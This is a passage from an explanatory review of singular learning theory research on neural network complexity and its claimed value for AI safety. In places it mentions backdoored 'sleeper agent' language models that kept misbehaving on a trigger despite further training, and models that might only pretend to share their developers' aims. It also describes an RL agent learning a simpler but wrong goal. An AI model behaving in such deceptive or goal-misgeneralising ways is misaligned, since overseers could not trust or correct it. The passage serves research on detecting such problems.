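Urdshals and colleagues compressed the networks mainly by quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a fixed number of values. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 or less. Over long stretches of training, this number rose linearly with the LLC estimate, with R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect line). The fits leave out some checkpoints that did not lie on the line, and the team excluded everything after step 90,000 because the original training runs looked unstable.

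Other kinds of compression gave less consistent results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly followed the LLC, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter model compressibility levelled off late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected trend, while adding the same amount to every weight gave no clear trend. Removing attention heads at random produced curves so ragged that the researchers did not compare them with the LLC.

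The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted compressibility against the training step and got curves of much the same shape. Any other quantity that grows steadily during training might have fitted about as well. A more demanding test would compare networks that have trained for the same length of time but differ in complexity.

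They are frank about the absolute values. Their estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which they list as a serious problem. They also found that the theoretically justified temperature did not give stable estimates, so they chose another by hand. Their settings are a long way from those of the linear benchmark:

| | Hitchcock and Hoogland | Urdshals and colleagues |
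|---|---|---|
| Largest network | 100 million parameters, linear | 6.9 billion parameters, transformer |
| Multiplier nβ | about 72,400 | 30 |
| Spring strength γ | 1 | 300 |
| Sampling steps | 50,000 | 4 runs of 100 or 200 |
| True LLC known | yes | no |

With a multiplier of 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' average loss is 3.3 higher than the trained model's. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, these networks typically give that token about one twenty-eighth of the probability that the trained model does. They are badly damaged language models, so their losses probably do not describe the region immediately around the trained model.

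Because of the temperature problem, Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of a single model, using the same settings throughout. They hypothesize that the distortion is then similar at every checkpoint. This use is much narrower than the one Hoogland and van Wingerden proposed in 2023, which was to compare two different models and learn whether one was deceptive.

The Pythia results are also weak evidence about frontier models, mainly because Pythia models have only gone through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Urdshals and colleagues say that their framework does not yet explain what models gain from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where frontier models acquire much of their behaviour. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since one estimate for the largest Pythia model took about three and a half hours on a single GPU.

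### An outside test in 2026

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun, three computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported the most direct outside test of the sampler at this scale. They found that with the standard spring strength, sampling in Pythia-1B moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. When they made the spring strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples carried information only about the spring, not the loss. So the usual method seems to have no good spring strength at this scale.

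They also give a formula that shows how the settings enter the estimate. If the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

which is close to 1/2 when μ is much larger than γ/nβ and close to zero when it is much smaller. At the Pythia settings in the table, the threshold γ/nβ is 10. In the linear benchmark it is about 0.000014. The losses and parameters are not on the same scale, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests why the Pythia estimates are so low: the estimator ignores every direction that isn't very steep.

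Ji and colleagues then built a version that keeps every sample inside the region where predictions hold. They applied it to all 144 attention heads and MLP layers of Pythia-1B. For comparison, they used a task with a known algorithm, choosing the right closing bracket in a nested sequence, and intervened on the components to identify which ones perform it. This gave them an independent account of what the parts of the network do, which the Pythia compression study lacked.

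Changes in a component's total curvature between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in its causal importance (median partial rank correlation 0.51). Because this compares changes, two quantities that both grow over training would not automatically produce the correlation, but most of it came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of a bracket-matching component after that component had formed. These results come from one task in one model, Pythia-1B, which picks the right closing bracket only about 60 per cent of the time.

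The results also reopen the argument about curvature. Hoogland and van Wingerden had dismissed flatness as the wrong thing to measure, though they granted in a footnote that the rank of the Hessian sets a lower bound on complexity. Ji and colleagues prove that a component's LLC is exactly half the number of independent ways its weights can change the predictions, provided that number is constant near the trained weights. In that case, the rank is enough to determine the LLC. Higher-order terms do affect the standard estimates in Pythia-1B, but this happens when the sampler leaves the region where the model's predictions stay the same.

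## Will the research make AI safer?

In July 2024, Murfet and a sceptical commenter debated online whether Timaeus's work would do much to reduce the risks from AI. The sceptic accepted that the theory had made some correct and non-trivial predictions, but doubted that they were useful. The gap between SGD and the posterior played little part in their disagreement.

The sceptic pointed out that anyone who wants to know when a small language model acquires an ability can simply test for it at intervals during training. The sceptic also doubted that the behaviours that matter for safety arrive in clean transitions, and expected networks to learn them diffusely, across a large share of their parameters. Such learning might involve no transitions, or a huge number of tiny ones that average out into something messy. That left the hope that a better understanding of learning would help somehow.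 The sceptic thought this hope justified some people working on the theory, but that many other, more direct approaches had a stronger case.

Murfet replied that alignment largely comes down to how models generalise. Like Hoogland and van Wingerden in 2023, he pointed out that very different solutions can do equally well in training and on safety tests. The training data may not fully express what developers want, so developers need a way to tell which kind of solution a model has learned. He saw λ as the obvious quantity to investigate. In his view, Timaeus's experiments were meant to validate the theory, and judging them only by their findings was "to miss the point".

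A validation experiment needs an independent check, which is why ordinary tests could reproduce the findings. For the same reason, those experiments could not show that the LLC reveals anything other methods miss.

### Stages that the loss does not show

Murfet did offer one kind of result that ordinary testing might miss. In mid-2023 he had used the free energy formula to predict stages of training in which the loss stays roughly constant while the LLC falls. He and his colleagues reported such stages in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how transformers learn to use information in their prompts. They followed the training of a three-million-parameter language model on internet text, and of small transformers that learned to do linear regression from examples in the prompt.

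The language model's stages included learning how often one word fragment follows another and, later, forming induction heads, which are parts of the network that spot a repeated phrase and continue it as before. In one stage of the language model and two stages of the regression transformers, the LLC estimate fell while the loss barely changed. Murfet said that two standard measures of curvature, the traces of the Hessian and of the Fisher information matrix, did not seem to reveal one of the regression stages.

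He granted that some simpler statistic, such as the size of a particular group of weights, might track each of these changes, but argued that without the LLC nobody would know which of thousands of statistics to watch. That is a reasonable case for using the LLC to decide where to look. However, the link to the theory is weaker than it sounds. When two solutions have equal loss, the leading terms of the free energy formula favour the simpler one at every sample size. The terms that the formula omits, or the path that SGD takes, must therefore explain why a network moves to the simpler solution late in training.

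The sceptic had another explanation for the stages in which the loss does drop. If an ability needs several components that are useless separately, its loss curve will be S-shaped anyway. For example, suppose performance is p = ab, where a and b are the strengths of two components that start small and equal, and gradient descent minimises ½(1 − ab)². Each component improves at a rate proportional to the strength of the other, which gives

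dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

If p starts at 0.0001, it takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 but only another 2.2 to reach 0.9. This calculation doesn't involve a posterior. It is still consistent with SLT, because learning starts slowly near a = b = 0, a critical point of the loss. But an S-shaped curve is therefore poor evidence for SLT in particular. The stages with flat loss are better evidence, since the sceptic's account makes no prediction about them. A commenter under Timaeus's founding announcement also asked people to say which sense of "phase transition" they meant.

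### Measuring one component at a time

The sceptic also asked how anyone could study transitions if they were happening everywhere at once. Murfet called this concern "well-taken" and said the refined LLC was basically Timaeus's response. Researchers calculate it by freezing most of the network and measuring the LLC of one component, by measuring the loss on a chosen kind of data, or by doing both.

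Hoogland described the first results in *38.2*, an interview with Filan. In a two-layer transformer, attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) with different jobs had recognisably different LLC curves over training. When the researchers measured the loss on code, the induction heads' LLCs rose and separated, and further analysis showed that one head had specialised in syntax and punctuation. Another refined LLC began to fall in the first layer while it was still rising in the second, which suggested information was moving between layers. The team followed this up and found a circuit, a group of heads working together, that helps match nested brackets.

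Hoogland thought that other techniques could also have sorted the heads, and the team confirmed the circuit by disabling heads and the connections between them. The refined LLC therefore gave them a useful lead in a very small model. This result does not resolve the sceptic's deeper doubt that the most concerning behaviours might not be localised in any component.

The two ended by agreeing that evidence was still missing. Murfet said that the proof was in the pudding and "the pudding has yet to arrive". He asked whether verified, non-trivial predictions about instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback would make a difference. The sceptic said that interesting predictions, or a notable improvement in predicting how models behave, would change their view a great deal, even if limited to some cases.

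A later reviewer of the developmental interpretability agenda was warmer, calling it one of the most interesting in alignment, but was not convinced that phase transitions should be the central object of study, because SLT might explain generalisation with or without them. The reviewer also named two gaps that had come up in the argument with Skalse: the step from Bayesian inference to SGD, and the question of what makes neural networks special. The reviewer thought SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning if researchers closed both gaps.

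### The safety studies promised in 2024

During the debate Murfet said Timaeus would soon announce projects on safety fine-tuning and deceptive alignment. Timaeus set out the plans in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a request for $670,000. One project concerned "sleeper agents", language models that other researchers had trained to misbehave when given a particular trigger. Further training against the bad behaviour had failed to remove it and had made the trigger more specific. Those researchers suspected that SGD is biased towards simple modifications, and Timaeus hoped to study this bias with refined LLCs. The other new projects were to detect such backdoors, to study jailbreaks that use very long prompts, and to build an evaluation based on more than a model's behaviour. Timaeus had also begun a project with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation,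 on how easily further training reverses safety fine-tuning.

Hoogland closed the project in August 2026, reporting that Timaeus had received only $80,680 of the money and that its priorities had changed. Timaeus built no backdoor detector and did not do the jailbreaking project, though it studied related questions in a paper on steering model behaviour, *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026). It never published the main study for the new evaluation, but used some of the ideas in the work on compressibility. The sleeper-agent project led to a position paper and contributed to later work on training data. Hoogland did not mention the project on reversing safety fine-tuning. Timaeus had still listed the topic among its near-term applications in a job notice, but no such study seems to have appeared.

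So the group did not produce the results Murfet had proposed as a test. This was partly due to a lack of money, and projects that were never tried are not evidence that the method fails. Hoogland also reported that someone outside the group had detected backdoors with the Bayesian influence function, a Timaeus method closely related to LLCs measured on chosen data.

Influence functions estimate how giving a training example more weight would change a model's behaviour. The usual versions need the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist when some of its eigenvalues are zero. Hoogland explained in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* that the Bayesian version instead measures how losses vary together across weights sampled near the trained network. It works better with large models but worse with large datasets. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) said the group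 believed it had matched or set the state of the art at predicting what happens when researchers retrain a model on altered data. This is the kind of prediction the sceptic asked for, though predicting the effect of a known change to the data is easier than predicting a dangerous behaviour nobody has seen.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses SLT to predict that an example's influence changes during training and peaks at phase transitions. If that holds widely, a single influence score for each example could fail to show when the example mattered most.

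### Choosing an algorithm through the data

In the same talk, Hoogland explained more specifically how the research could make AI safer. He argued that training data shapes a network's internal structure, which determines how the network behaves in new situations. Alignment methods such as fine-tuning on good examples are ordinary training methods with different data, he said, so a theory of how data shapes structure would let developers choose that data deliberately.

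Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this idea in small models. They start with susceptibilities, which measure how much some property of a network's structure, such as the LLC of a component, responds when an example gets slightly more weight. If χ is the table of susceptibilities and dh is a small change in the data weights, the resulting change in structure is

dμ = χ dh

To obtain a desired change, they run the equation backwards:

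dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, which selects the smallest change in the data that would work.

They first applied this to induction heads in the three-million-parameter language model. They used susceptibilities to identify the relevant tokens, most of which were in repeated phrases, then trained four models at each of four weightings of those tokens. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With a weight of four, they formed sooner, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. Someone who already knew what induction heads do could probably have achieved much of this by removing repeated phrases from the data.

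Their other experiment is closer to Murfet's argument about solutions that fit the data equally well. Small transformers learned to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. One rule, Nested, checks that the brackets match properly, while another, Equal-Count, only compares the number of opening and closing brackets. The training data left out every string on which the rules disagree, such as "))((", so both rules fit it perfectly. Most models used Equal-Count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.31.

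Wang and Murfet looked for examples that raised the LLC of one solution more than that of the other, and generated more of them. Adding strings that would be valid except for two extra closing brackets raised the LLC of Nested models and barely affected that of Equal-Count models. All 100 models trained on this data learned Equal-Count, and their average accuracy on the omitted strings fell to 0.004. Adding a different set of strings raised the average accuracy to 0.497. The two rules give the same answer on every added string, so the researchers changed how the models generalised without showing them a case where the rules differ.

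This is the best evidence so far that SLT can help to shape behaviour, but two details limit its relevance to safety. First, Wang and Murfet needed trained models of both kinds to calculate the susceptibilities, and they told them apart with an ordinary test. Researchers might have no such test if the undesirable solution were a model that only pretended to share its developers' aims. Second, the strings that increased accuracy worked for an unexpected reason: the researchers chose them to raise the LLC of Equal-Count models, but the LLC fell for both kinds of model, and fell more for Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that their equation may have failed because it is exact only for infinitesimal changes.

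Hoogland described susceptibilities as the first correction to a model's expected behaviour when its data changes slightly, and suggested that a few higher-order corrections might cover larger changes. But the bracket experiment shows that the first correction can get even the direction of an effect wrong in a tiny model. Hoogland has also said that the applied work on deceptive alignment continues in this paper and targets biases in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The two main experiments in the paper's January version don't involve reward models.

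Van Wingerden's recent interpretability work also uses susceptibilities. *Towards Spectroscopy*, which he co-wrote with Gordon, Murfet and others, groups tokens by how a small Pythia model responds to them. Half of the groups match features that sparse autoencoders, a more common interpretability tool, find in a larger Pythia model. This agreement suggests that the groups reflect something real, but it is not a prediction about behaviour.

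### Reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives rewards, but Watanabe's theorems did not cover this kind of training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of the free energy formula that replaces the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The theorem assumes that no attempt can earn more than the optimal expected reward from its starting position. This holds, for example, when actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy.

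They predicted that agents would move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. To test this, they trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In a fixed share of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Across 25 runs with the same settings, the average LLC estimates rose as the policy improved:

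| Policy | Average LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 |
| Head for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 |

If training stopped at the middle stage, the mouse would often ignore the cheese and go to the corner. Elliott and colleagues use this to illustrate a general risk. Their formula favours a simpler policy over a better one when

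δλ > (n / log n) · δG

where δλ is the amount of complexity saved and δG is the extra regret. Taking the averages in the table at face value, δλ between the last two policies is about 203. A Bayesian learner that had seen 10,000 attempts would then prefer the corner policy unless going straight to the cheese reduced regret by more than about 0.19. An agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal because that goal is simpler, even though the reward favours the right one.

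The experiment confirms a prediction in a new setting, and the risk it demonstrates is relevant to alignment. But the jumps between policies were visible in the mouse's regret and movements, so the sceptic's first objection still applies. As in the grokking exchange, a cruder measure of complexity might also have risen. Elliott and colleagues say the precise relation between their posterior and SGD is still an open question.

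After the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, the LLC estimate gradually fell in every run while the policy hardly changed, much as Murfet had predicted for stages with constant loss. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) examined these hidden changes more closely in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*. Early in training, certain starting positions stood out in the susceptibilities. By altering the training distribution, the researchers found that these positions helped to drive the later switch to the optimal policy. The susceptibilities at the end of training also contained some information about when earlier transitions had happened.

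This is a better answer to the claim that ordinary testing would suffice, since the method detected internal differences that were not visible in the policy. These differences matter for safety only if they affect what an agent does later, such as after more training or in a new environment. Murfet suggested one such link in 2024, predicting that components whose LLC has risen and then fallen would be harder to change by further training. Confirming this in a large model would help developers decide when to intervene.

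### From Timaeus to Resolution

In June 2026, Hoogland, Murfet, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus joined staff of the UK AI Security Institute to found Sequent, which soon became Resolution. Timaeus has since merged into Resolution, whose head of research is Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. Resolution plans to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches to alignment, "all of which could fail", and to automate much of the research.

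The founders give SLT a narrower role than Timaeus's original agenda did. They write that it might supply "the knobs" (when to intervene in training) but not the settings (what behaviour to aim for). They hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. This concedes part of the sceptic's third point, because even a successful theory of learning would need other work to make a model safe.

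Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, then granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. It made the decision six weeks after the first conversation. The grant shows the funder's confidence in the team and its portfolio, but it is not evidence that SLT makes AI safer. The money is also meant to pay for finding obstacles that show why alignment is hard, so it could be useful for Resolution to find that one of its own approaches does not work.
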